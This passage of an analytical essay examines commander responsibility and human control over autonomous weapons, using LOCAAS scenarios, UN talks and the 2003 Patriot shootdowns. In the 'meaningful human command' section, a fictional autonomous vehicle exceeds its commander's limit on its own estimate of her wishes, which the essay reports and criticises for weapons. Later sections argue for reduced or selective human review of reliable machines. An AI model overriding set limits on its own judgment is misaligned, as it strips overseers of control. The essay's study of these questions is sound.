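Wood's argument seems right about whose attack it is. If the commander chose the box, the time and the target class with a good understanding of the weapon, the strike on the crane truck is hers, even though a machine picked the vehicle. But she may still need to intervene later. One of Wood's own examples shows the problem. He imagines that a smart thermostat, which he can adjust only in the morning, cools his office while a colleague with a medical condition is visiting, and the colleague may fall ill. Wood says that the thermostat was under his control all along and that he simply forgot about his guest.

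Now suppose the colleague arrives unannounced at noon. Nobody was careless in the morning, and only a thermostat that Wood can reset at noon would help. Article 57(2)(b) exists for cases like this, in which the facts change after a careful person has made a reasonable plan.

### The case for a human who can always intervene

Human Rights Watch argued in 2016 that humans should control "individual attacks, not simply overall operations" (quoted in Wood). In a statement to the UN talks, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked governments to keep two safeguards in their draft: the ability to deactivate a weapon, and a rule that only a human can change its targets and mission parameters.

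*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists the ability to intervene as one of four elements common in definitions of "meaningful human control". The other three are operators with the training and information to understand the weapon, thorough testing for reliability, and a system of accountability covering the weapon's whole life. Under these definitions, the operator needs both a way to stop the weapon and enough time to take in what is happening and decide.

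One argument for such a requirement is that nobody can foresee everything. When a weapon searches a changing area for half an hour, the unpredictability that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns about is a strong reason to want a communications link to it.

The ICRC also has a moral objection. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds, quoted in KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), considers it a red line to let an algorithm determine who lives and dies, and thinks better technology cannot fix the problem. A human override does not satisfy this objection, because if an operator watches LOCAAS select a vehicle and lets the attack go ahead, the machine has still made the selection. Someone who finds that intolerable should want a person to choose every target.

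Wood replies that a rule requiring direct control over individual attacks would prohibit many existing defences that few people object to, such as systems that shoot down incoming missiles with no human in or on the loop. Such a rule would also have prohibited CAPTOR, even though it was low-risk without any supervision.

So a universal requirement looks too broad, but it has the advantage of relying less on the commander's good judgment than Wood's approach does. An inspector can check whether a weapon has a working abort function much more easily than whether hundreds of officers, many of them in a hurry, set sensible limits. Wood assumes good faith because no rule would restrain people who ignore all rules, but many officers mean well and still cut corners.

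### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an influential account of meaningful human control in 2018. It has two conditions, which Wood quotes and criticises:

- **Tracking.** The system must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. These include plain facts, such as whether an object is a tank.
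- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one relevant person with a proper moral understanding of it.

When the weapon attacked the crane truck, it failed to track the commander's reason for the attack, which was to destroy missile launchers. Tracing might still succeed if she understood how the weapon selects targets and what it was likely to confuse, but it would fail if she had only learned which button to press and nobody else in the chain understood the risk.

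Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires and are not flexible enough to adjust to the morally relevant features of their surroundings. Wood answers that no rule of international law requires a weapon to track reasons, and that an owner controls an ordinary thermostat even though it tracks none. He adds that a man who fires a gun blindly into the air controls his weapon but uses that control criminally.

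Wood is right about the law, but the tracking condition is more plausible if "system" means the weapon together with the people and procedures around it. A submarine minefield laid where there are no civilians could meet the condition, because the reasons for and against an attack there hardly change. A LOCAAS over farmland could meet it if someone were watching the roads and could call the weapon off. Without that person, the weapon might not respond when the reasons changed.

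This version does not require constant supervision, and supervision alone may not satisfy it. A bored operator who doesn't understand the display could sit beside an abort button all day without making the weapon any more responsive to moral reasons.

### Command in place of control

Hepworth and colleagues, based in Australia, want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They start from mission command, which many Western armed forces follow. Under this philosophy, a superior sets the purpose and limits of a mission and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. They would extend this to machines, so that a commander would state her intent and the machine would use "disciplined initiative" within it.

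They illustrate the idea with a fictional unmanned vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander picks one of three routes and orders the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify her and recommend what to do. Dust slows the vehicle, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, and it goes on without asking. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, which fails because it is in a communications dead zone. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves once the news reaches her.

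The vehicle went beyond a limit its commander had set, based on its own estimate of what she would have wanted. That was sensible for an ambulance, because waiting could have killed the patient, but it is a bad model for a weapon. LOCAAS might likewise extend its search into a village because the launchers seemed to have gone there. Directive 3000.09 instead requires a weapon that reaches its limits to stop or ask its operator.

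Accountability for the result is also a problem. A lieutenant who exceeds her orders can explain why, and her superiors can discipline her. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, does not apply to machines. They would instead place accountability with the military unit as a whole. That fits poorly with the US Army's rule that one person bears total responsibility for a command. If the whole unit answers for a strike, it may be hard to get an explanation from any one person.

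Live control is vulnerable in war because an intelligent enemy will try to cut the link between operator and machine. A system that depends on a constant connection may fail when the operator most needs it. A commander who counts on being able to intervene should therefore decide before launch what the weapon will do if it loses contact. For a weapon searching near civilians, the safe default is usually to abandon the attack.

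### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. The passage about AI initiating actions while humans monitor comes from a new chapter on the future of targeting, according to Bloomberg News. The doctrine warns that the speed of future warfare may require American forces to adopt "completely autonomous systems". It also cautions against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix states that automation does not replace human thinking.

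Under the doctrine, commanders are responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their area, and for following the law of war and the rules of engagement, no matter which automated tool they use.

Responsibility for timing is difficult when software begins an action, because the commander has not chosen the moment and may have last made a deliberate decision when she switched the system on weeks earlier. Her judgment under Article 57(2)(a) would then have to cover a much longer and less predictable period than a LOCAAS search. She could limit what she has to judge by specifying the conditions under which the software may begin an attack, or by making sure that someone has the time and authority to stop each attack. Without either measure, she could see a mistake by monitoring the system but could not prevent it.

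As Lyngaas reports, the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process armed forces may use AI, so it does not explicitly rule out such a system.

### What governments have agreed

The 11 guiding principles of 2019 require humans to retain responsibility but leave open how much control a responsible person needs. By November 2024, negotiators had a draft that would ban the use of autonomous weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair of the talks asked whether people could exercise that control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. Wood and his opponents disagree over essentially the same question.

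The experts finished their report in early September 2026 without settling the question. They agreed by consensus that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, but governments read those words differently. Turkey said for the record that they do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript. A week later, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, Russia wanted each state to decide on the forms and methods of control, while Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control.

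Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it. The chair told the later meeting that the negotiators' report still requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. This requirement preserves some of what predictability was meant to secure and helps a commander before launch, but it does little to replace traceability, which matters most for investigation. If a weapon destroys itself and leaves no record of why it attacked, an investigator may be unable to tell an error within limits from a malfunction.

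In November, governments met in Geneva to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating rules. KPBS reports that the United States suggested five years of talks on nonbinding guidelines. Decisions require consensus, so any country could block an agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that after a night of bargaining, the delegates agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. They can therefore start drafting, but they have not decided whether the accord will require anyone to be able to stop a weapon after launch.

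## Errors within programmed limits

When LOCAAS destroys a crane truck, it may have malfunctioned, or it may have done exactly what people built and set it to do, which is an error within limits. Commanders cause some errors within limits almost entirely by themselves, but they could have prevented others only by not launching the weapon.

### Five ways to hit the wrong target

| What went wrong | How it could destroy a crane truck | Error within limits? | Who could have prevented it |
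|---|---|---|---|
| A known error rate showed itself | Tests found that the weapon mistakes one heavy vehicle in several thousand for a launcher, and it met that vehicle | Yes | The officials who accepted the rate and the commander who accepted it here, though perhaps only by giving up the attack |
| The commander set the limits too wide | The box took in a construction site for no good reason | Yes | The commander and the staff who advised her |
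| The designers wrote the target description too broadly | The library entry fits anything with a long boom on a heavy chassis | Yes | Designers, testers and approvers, and the commander if she could have asked about it or narrowed it |
| The surroundings differed from those in the tests | The testers used empty desert, where there were no cranes | Yes, if the weapon otherwise worked as designed | Whoever sent it there, and testers who did not explain what they had left out |
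| The weapon malfunctioned, or an enemy tampered with it | A sensor failed, or a hacker changed the library | No | Manufacturers, maintainers and security staff, and the commander if she had warning |

An enemy can also cause an error within programmed limits without tampering with the weapon. If he fits a dummy missile tube to a civilian truck, the weapon attacks because the truck matches a description in its target library. The fault lies in that description, which was too easy to imitate.

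A "known" error rate is less certain than it sounds. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (CNAS, 2016) applies the theory of "normal accidents" to weapons. According to this theory, rare failures are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, and engineers often cannot predict how frequent they will be. Scharre also points out that identical weapons share their flaws, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to all make exactly the same mistake. If one LOCAAS confuses cranes with launchers, the others probably do too, so launching 20 of them does not spread the commander's risk.

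His comparison of two radar-hunting weapons shows why the width of the limits matters. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that the operator already has in mind. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same flaw and sometimes mistook a civilian radar for a military one, the Harpy would have over 30 times as long to find a civilian radar.

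None of the five kinds covers a crew that misreads accurate data from a machine. When the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, its crew had reported that the aircraft was descending, although the ship's Aegis system had supplied accurate data showing that it was climbing. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, traces part of that mistake to a display that did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to work it out themselves in combat.

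### The Tornado

Accidents rarely have a single cause, and the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 had many. The batteries were in the Gulf to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a US Patriot battery was tracking an RAF Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

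Scharre explains that the battery was in a semi-automatic mode, so a person had to approve the shot, and did. The British inquiry calls the battery "autonomous" because it was operating apart from its battalion headquarters, not because it fired by itself.

The RAF board of inquiry, whose findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), identified eight contributory factors. The most important for a commander's duties are these:

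- **Classification criteria.** The programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.
- **Rules of engagement.** They were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.
- **Doctrine and training.** Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Had this crew waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.
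- **Isolation.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
- **Identification.** The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about, most likely a loss of power. The battery also lacked the codes for one of the IFF modes that coalition aircraft used.

According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory report, puts the time at less than ten seconds. Either way, the crew could do little more than check the screen, send the query and follow their rules. The American investigators found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

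### The F/A-18

On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to his carrier from central Iraq in an F/A-18. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile.

US Central Command released a summary of its investigation 20 months later. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the air defence command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front also mistook the jet for a missile. The matching reports increased confidence in the identification, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

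John Hawley, the engineering psychologist who wrote the 2007 report, led the Army's study of Patriot operators after the shootdowns. His *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) differs from Central Command's account of what the command centre ordered. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had kept the batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, apparently so that they could check again before anything fired. When the missile track appeared, the officer directing the battle from the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But a battery in automatic mode with a ready launcher engages whatever it has classified as a threat, and the first available launcher fired.

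Hawley writes that there was no ballistic missile and that electromagnetic interference had produced a false track. According to Ding, Patriot radars could create such "ghost tracks" when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft. When the interceptor turned on its own seeker to look for a missile, it found the F/A-18 instead. If this is right, the agreement between the batteries was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because the same interference could have produced the false track at both.

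An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, because he had not terminated the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports, without giving details, that investigators also found violations of standard launch procedures. It is therefore less clear than in the Tornado case that everyone followed the rules.

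### Placing the causes

| Cause | Aircraft | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Missile criteria broad enough to fit a descending jet | Tornado | Target description too broad |
| Self-defence rules that let a crew fire on that classification | Tornado | Limits too wide |
| An identification system that had done badly in exercises | Tornado | Known error rate |
| A fault in the aircraft's IFF | Tornado | Malfunction, but not of the weapon |
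| False track from radar interference | F/A-18 | Surroundings the tests did not cover |
| Automatic mode, with only the standby setting to prevent a launch | F/A-18 | Limits too wide |

The battery's missing equipment and codes, which do not fit any of the five kinds, were failures to prepare the crew and made the other errors harder to catch.

The false track is the hardest cause to classify. It fits better under "untested surroundings", because the interference seems to have come from how units had arranged working radars in the field, although a radar that reports a nonexistent missile could reasonably count as malfunctioning. The Tornado shootdown is a clearer case of an error within limits. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, draws the lesson that "automatic systems will work within the parameters given to them".

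The Defense Science Board found three shortfalls in Patriot's performance across the whole campaign. The military's encrypted IFF performed very poorly, which the board called "not exactly a surprise" because many training exercises had shown it. Air defence systems did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not this war, in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control.

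The same figures show how a low error rate can mislead a commander. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,500. This rate is rough, because some flights never came near a battery and others passed several. But Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war, so two in 11, or 18 per cent, were attacks on friendly aircraft. When friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, nearly one in five of a system's engagements can be errors even if it identifies almost every aircraft correctly.

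Commanders could have used that ratio when they set the limits. The physicist Theodore Postol suggested something similar a few weeks after the invasion began, in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. He said that with the Iraqi air force grounded, there was no reason ever to fire at an airplane. But a ban on shooting at aircraft would not have saved the Tornado's crew, because the Patriot crew thought they were shooting at a missile. A useful limit would have had to restrict how the Patriot crew responded to an apparent anti-radiation missile, for example by requiring confirmation from a second source before firing. That would have delayed their response if the missile had been real.

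### The argument that responsibility shifts

Nobody on the Tornado's side or in the Patriot battery wanted that outcome, and the crew who fired had complied with their rules of engagement. It is natural to think that people in their position have done their part, and that the responsibility lies elsewhere. Applied to a commander who activates an autonomous weapon, the argument runs:

1. The armed forces approved the weapon for use within certain limits.
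2. The commander kept it within those limits.
3. The harm came from the machine's classification.
4. Nobody answers for an outcome they did not choose.

Therefore the commander does not answer for the harm.

This argument is partly right. Armed forces approve weapons centrally so that each officer does not have to repeat the engineers' work, and it would be unfair to tell a commander to trust a weapon and then blame her for trusting it. Following the rules of engagement did help the crew that shot down the Tornado, but it did not clear everyone. The British board found that those rules had contributed to the deaths, which drew attention to the people who wrote the rules. A commander who sets the limits for an autonomous weapon is in the position of those rule-writers as well as the crew.

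Approving a weapon for a kind of use records a judgment that it is good enough for that use. That judgment can be wrong, and the accepted use can change faster than the weapon improves. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, the Army's guidance to units was not to use the automatic mode. Hawley reports that a contractor's engineer told him they had adapted the logic for that mode from Safeguard, a system designed to fight a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space, where there is much less to confuse with a warhead. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army came to rely on the automatic mode, even though operational tests had repeatedly shown that the system misclassified what it was tracking and developers had not fully fixed the problem.

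The weapon's users may not know about such results. In 2003 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, warned that troops might get weapons without knowing the capabilities and limitations that proper testing would reveal.

LOCAAS did stay within its programmed limits in the crane truck case, but if the commander chose those limits, that proves little about her responsibility. If she draws the box around a village to save the trouble of planning a better one, and the weapon hits a tractor there, she cannot defend herself by pointing out that it never left the box. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post accepts that commanders are not to blame for mistakes they could not have anticipated or prevented, but holds them responsible for sending a weapon into an area full of civilians or defining its rules of engagement too broadly.

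The wide limits were a choice, as events after the loss of the F/A-18 show. The Air Force, which had operational control, withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved. No Patriot unit fired again in the invasion. The restriction was seriously dangerous because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain approval, and Hawley thinks it was lucky that no more came. It may have been the wrong decision, but someone had to weigh the danger to friendly pilots against the danger to troops on the ground, which the software could not do.

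The machine's classification was only one cause of the Tornado shootdown. In a statement to the British Parliament, Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, said that no single cause was to blame. The factors he named included the failure of the Tornado's IFF, the weak rules of engagement and the broad criteria programmed into Patriot. If the rules had required more confirmation, or the crew had waited a little longer, the computer's mistake might have harmed nobody.

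A later cause does not cancel an earlier one. LOCAAS classifies the crane truck as a launcher only because somebody sent it to classify vehicles there. Scharre notes that the person who uses an autonomous weapon remains responsible for ensuring beforehand that the engagement is lawful, even though the weapon selects its own targets. Overcash goes further in *Who's to Blame*, a law school blog post. He argues that because a commander must reasonably understand the weapon before deploying it, she is accountable for its actions even when the programming was faulty. He is right that she must answer for those actions, but his view is too harsh if it means that she deserves blame for a programming fault that no reasonable question would have uncovered.

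### Is accepting a risk a choice?

The argument depends mainly on the claim that nobody answers for an outcome they did not choose. As a claim about answerability, this plainly conflicts with military practice. The captain of the Fitzgerald did not choose to collide with a merchant ship, but he still had to account for the collision.

It is more plausible as a claim about culpability, since people generally do not deserve blame for bad luck. But "choose" is ambiguous. Although the commander did not choose to attack a crane truck, she chose to use a weapon that sometimes attacks the wrong objects in a place where such objects were present.

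Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose tests show that LOCAAS attacks a wrong object on one launch in 500. A commander who authorises 100 launches in similar conditions has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one wrong strike:

1 − (499/500)^100 ≈ 0.18

If a weapon makes two errors in every 1,000 launches, a general who authorises 1,000 launches should expect two errors. He cannot know in advance which launches will go wrong, and he would prevent the errors if he could. But they would not surprise him, and it would be odd for him to say they had nothing to do with his decision. He also decides whether to keep the weapon away from roads, if that would halve the number of errors.

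The law already treats accepting a risk as a choice. A commander who bombs a headquarters expecting that the blast may kill people in the next building must judge whether the expected deaths are excessive, even though she doesn't want them and doesn't know who will die. That judgment should also include the chance that an autonomous weapon will mistake its target.

A commander who chooses a risk deserves blame only if a reasonable commander would not have taken it, or would have reduced it first. So even if this account makes every death in war somebody's choice, including deaths from risks so small that no sensible person would think about them, it does not follow that somebody is to blame for every death.

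The objection is stronger when the commander has little idea of the risk. In *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, Scherer (2016) imagines a learning weapon that has served in several parts of the world without breaking the law. A lieutenant in Sana'a who has lost men to snipers orders it to strike any sniper nests it detects. He has given such orders before without incident. The weapon attacks a house because similar houses often hid snipers in the Caucasus, where it had fought earlier, and kills ten civilians. Soldiers familiar with the street would have known that glare from a nearby building made the house a poor place for a sniper.

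The weapon made this error in surroundings that the tests did not cover, though its record would have reassured most people. Scherer argues that to foresee such an error, an officer would need to know both how that model of weapon learns and what that particular unit had learned. The lieutenant probably could not know the second. He could, however, have asked whether anyone had tried the weapon in this city, or had it report suspected nests to his squad before firing. If neither was practicable with snipers shooting at his men, it is hard to see what he did wrong. The officers who sent him a weapon that had learned in another war had more time to ask, so their decision needs more justification than his.

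### Meeting a duty and losing it

A commander who took all feasible care may be free of culpability when her weapon hits a crane truck that nobody had reason to expect, but the weapon did not relieve her of the duty of care. Suppose a second commander launches an identical weapon into the same area with identical settings, which he copied from an old order without looking at a map. His weapon hits the same crane truck for the same reason. If the duty had passed to the weapon at activation, or if staying within approved limits were enough to satisfy it, neither commander would be culpable. But the second commander is culpable because he neglected the duty, and the care that the first commander took before the launch is the only difference between them.

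The fact that a weapon stayed within its programmed limits does not prove that the commander is blameless. An investigator still has to find out who chose the limits, what they knew about the weapon and the area, and which precautions they could have taken. These questions concern whether a person met a duty, and they would be pointless if that duty had passed to the machine.

Other people's duties may matter just as much as the commander's. Jenks and Roff's *AI Enabled Weapons* proposes that when violations by an approved weapon were objectively foreseeable, the officials who reviewed it should be criminally liable instead of the commander. This is the most promising version of the argument for shifting responsibility away from commanders, because it moves it to other people who could have prevented the harm. It seems fair when the reviewers had test results that the commander could not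 have obtained, but less fair when both could foresee the problem. Ding writes that Patriot operators and pilots knew the system had trouble identifying friendly aircraft, and that pilots feared flying where Patriots were tracking. But Hawley's 2007 report found that warnings about misclassification had not reached operator training, and that the Army had let users go on believing the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Commanders who had heard the pilots' complaints had a reason to narrow the system's limits, whatever the reviewers had failed to do.

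A commander's duty continues after she has first met it. After the Tornado was lost, the people in charge of Patriot knew that it could classify a friendly jet as a missile, and they sensibly ordered the launchers to standby. But this left the automatic mode on and depended on every officer remembering what "ready" would do. That precaution might have been adequate before the war, but it needed closer examination after two men had died. After the F/A-18 was lost, commanders restricted the batteries again, and the U.S. Army later reported changes to hardware, software and tactics. None of these people would have had any reason to act if responsibility had passed to the machine.

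An error still needs to be explained even when no one is to blame for it. White's father, a former combat pilot, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible and wanted no punishment. The military still owed him an account of how his son died, but Central Command's summary did not explain why its operators mistook an F/A-18 for a missile.

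## Whether a reliable machine lowers the duty of oversight

Commanders had good reasons to distrust Patriot by the time it shot down the F/A-18. But if LOCAAS had entered service and flown 300 missions without hitting a wrong target, its commander might well have wondered whether she still had a duty to oversee it.

There is good support for the claim that a commander always owes some oversight of a weapon she uses, however reliable it is. People often confuse this with the stronger claim that reliability never reduces how much oversight she owes, so that a weapon with 300 clean missions needs as much watching as one on its first flight. The stronger claim is false, and people who defend it make the weaker one easier to dismiss.

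### Why some duty remains

Every launch, the 301st as much as the first, exposes people to a danger they would not otherwise face, though a better weapon makes that danger smaller. Anyone who creates a danger and can still affect it has to take feasible care to control it. A farmer who burns stubble, for example, has to watch the wind even if his last 50 fires stayed inside the field.

The law of armed conflict works in much the same way. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, discusses what "constant" means in Additional Protocol I's duty of constant care. He draws on the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a guide to the law on cyber operations by a group of legal experts that included him. The group concluded that the duty continues throughout an operation, so the people running it need to know what is happening at all times, not only while they prepare. The manual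 is not binding, but the rule it interprets repeats the Protocol's wording almost exactly.

Jensen's view is useful here because he does not oppose autonomous weapons. He argues that no rule requires human judgment in selecting targets, and that armed forces should aim for the best possible application of the law, whether or not a human applies it. Even so, he thinks the duty to take precautions binds commanders who order autonomous weapons into battle. He also expects the weapon to be able to cancel an attack based on evidence from its own sensors or from outside. A weapon that could do this would need less watching, but someone would still have to send it the outside evidence.

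A clean record does not replace this care, partly because it proves less than it seems to. If LOCAAS really hit a wrong target on one mission in 100, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 missions without an error:

(99/100)^300 ≈ 0.05

So the record makes an error rate much above 1 per cent unlikely, but a commander cannot tell from it whether the weapon errs once in 500 missions or never.

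The machine's record is also a poor guide to today's mission unless that mission resembles the earlier ones. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, quotes the legal scholar Marta Bo's warning that an accuracy rate comes from a sample of data and may not show how the same model will work in new circumstances. Heller answers that the same is true of soldiers, since no exercise can prepare them for everything they will meet and no army can expose them to a realistic fear of death in training. He is right, and this is a good reply to someone who wants to ban the weapons because tests are imperfect. But it gives a commander no reason to stop watching a machine and, if anything, explains why armies also keep an eye on soldiers who did well in training.

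An enemy has every reason to create conditions that differ from those in which a weapon was tested. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* lists camouflage, deception and electronic warfare among the ways to distort what an AI system observes. Most such systems stop learning before they are fielded, but some could keep updating in use and come to differ from the version that passed the tests. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American AI policy group ARI, recommends certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, to establish where a system can be trusted and when it is most likely to fail. That information would help a commander a great deal, but only if somebody compares it with the conditions in which the weapon will be used.

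The commander can make that comparison because she has information that the weapon lacks. She may hear that a ceasefire starts at noon, that an aid convoy has changed its route, or that another unit's LOCAAS hit a crane truck yesterday. She can also ground the remaining weapons, warn the convoy or redraw the box.

Commanders keep some of these powers even when nobody can communicate with the weapon. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Homeland Security News Wire reports that the wreck contained cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator, and that Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded it had guided itself. If so, the people who launched it could not have called it off, but they could still find out what it hit before launching another.

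The argument supports only the weak version, that a commander who can still affect a danger owes some care about it. It does not establish how much care the commander owes, or that somebody must watch every weapon in real time.

### The same weapon in two places

An example with invented numbers shows why the amount of oversight should vary. Suppose a weapon flags 95 per cent of the launchers and 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles it examines, and attacks whatever it flags unless a reviewer intervenes. Commanders use it in a farming district and in a military staging area, and it examines 1,000 vehicles in each. They can add a reviewer, who stops 70 per cent of the wrong engagements but also 10 per cent of the right ones.

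| | Farming district | Staging area |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers present | 20 | 200 |
| Civilian vehicles present | 980 | 800 |
| Launchers flagged | 19 | 190 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 9.8 | 8 |
| Share of engagements that are wrong | 34% | 4% |
| Wrong strikes the reviewer prevents | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| Right strikes the reviewer stops | 1.9 | 19 |

The weapon is identical in both places, but about one in three of its engagements is wrong in one and one in 25 in the other. Calling a weapon "reliable" can mean that it rarely misjudges a vehicle or that few of its attacks hit the wrong one. When targets are rare, a weapon can be reliable in the first sense but not the second, as Patriot was in 2003. Range tests mostly measure how often a weapon misjudges vehicles. A commander needs to know how many of its attacks are likely to be wrong, and to judge that she has to know what vehicles are in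 the area.

If 180 launchers leave the staging area overnight and the civilian vehicles stay, the share of wrong engagements rises from 4 per cent to about 30 per cent. The weapon has not changed and its record looks as good as before, so somebody has to notice that the launchers have gone.

The weapon makes nearly as many mistakes in the staging area as in the farming district, and the reviewer prevents nearly as many. But review lets far more launchers escape in the staging area. Between three and four escape there for each wrong strike prevented, while in the farming district one escapes for every three to four wrong strikes prevented.

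Whether reviewing every engagement is worthwhile depends on what the launchers would do next. If each is about to fire at a city, the reviews could lead to more civilian deaths than they prevent. If the launchers have run out of missiles, the commander can let some go.

Whether review is worthwhile also depends on how accurate the weapon is. Suppose engineers cut the rate at which it flags civilian vehicles from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. In the farming district it would then make about one wrong attack instead of ten, and the reviewer would prevent 0.7 wrong strikes but also block 1.9 right ones. Review was clearly worthwhile before the improvement, but its value is doubtful afterwards. The strong version of the claim does not allow for this difference, because it would require the same reviewer in every case.

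But the commander can also review only some engagements. Suppose that six of the eight wrong engagements in the staging area, but only 20 of the 190 right ones, would happen near a public road. Reviewing just the engagements near the road prevents 4.2 wrong strikes and loses two right ones. Compared with full review, that prevents three-quarters as many wrong strikes and loses about a tenth as many right ones. She can do this only if someone has worked out where the weapon's mistakes occur.

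The Blaze's opinion column *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* (2026) reaches a similar view by applying the three weapons control orders used in air defence. It would let an autonomous weapon attack warships in the Taiwan Strait under weapons free or weapons tight, but require a human to authorise each engagement in downtown Tehran. This is a persuasive argument against uniform supervision, but it assumes that civilian traffic in the strait would be minimal. Merchant ships normally crowd those waters, and some might be slow to leave, so a commander would have to check for them before giving the looser order and be ready to tighten it.

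### When the machine is better than the people

If a machine makes fewer mistakes than the people watching it, their interventions may do more harm than good. A prudent commander would then stop them from intervening. Heller (2023) challenged objections to autonomous weapons that rest on the weapons not being human. In a later essay, he concludes that humans should be in the loop when we cannot trust the weapon and out of it when we can. Researchers use the term "undertrust" for disregarding a machine's advice without good reason.

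Human soldiers often misidentify targets. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, report that friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost in the 1991 Gulf War, and that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan. They presumably mean casualties caused by the American-led coalition, since insurgents caused most of the total. Noise, heat, lack of sleep and fear make soldiers worse at identifying what they see, and soldiers who expect to see an enemy tend to see one. Trabucco and Heller conclude that banning a machine that follows the law better than soldiers do would mean preferring more death to less.

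A reviewer can be useful without being better than the machine. The mediocre reviewer in the invented example lets through 30 per cent of the weapon's mistakes and wrongly blocks a tenth of its correct attacks. In the farming district he still cuts the share of wrong engagements from 34 per cent to about 15 per cent, because he and the weapon make different mistakes. If he trusted the same blurred image for the same reasons, he would make the same mistakes and his review would not prevent them.

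An operator who is worse than the machine at recognising launchers will usually be wrong to overrule its identifications, but he may still know of a reason not to attack. If he has just heard about a ceasefire, for example, he should stop the attack even though he does not doubt that the vehicle is a launcher.

The objection does hold for an operator who looks at the same picture as the weapon, reads it less accurately and has two seconds to decide. That operator should usually not intervene, and a commander would be sensible to make that an order. She could tell her operators to step in when they know a fact the weapon lacks, but not because a shape looks odd to them.

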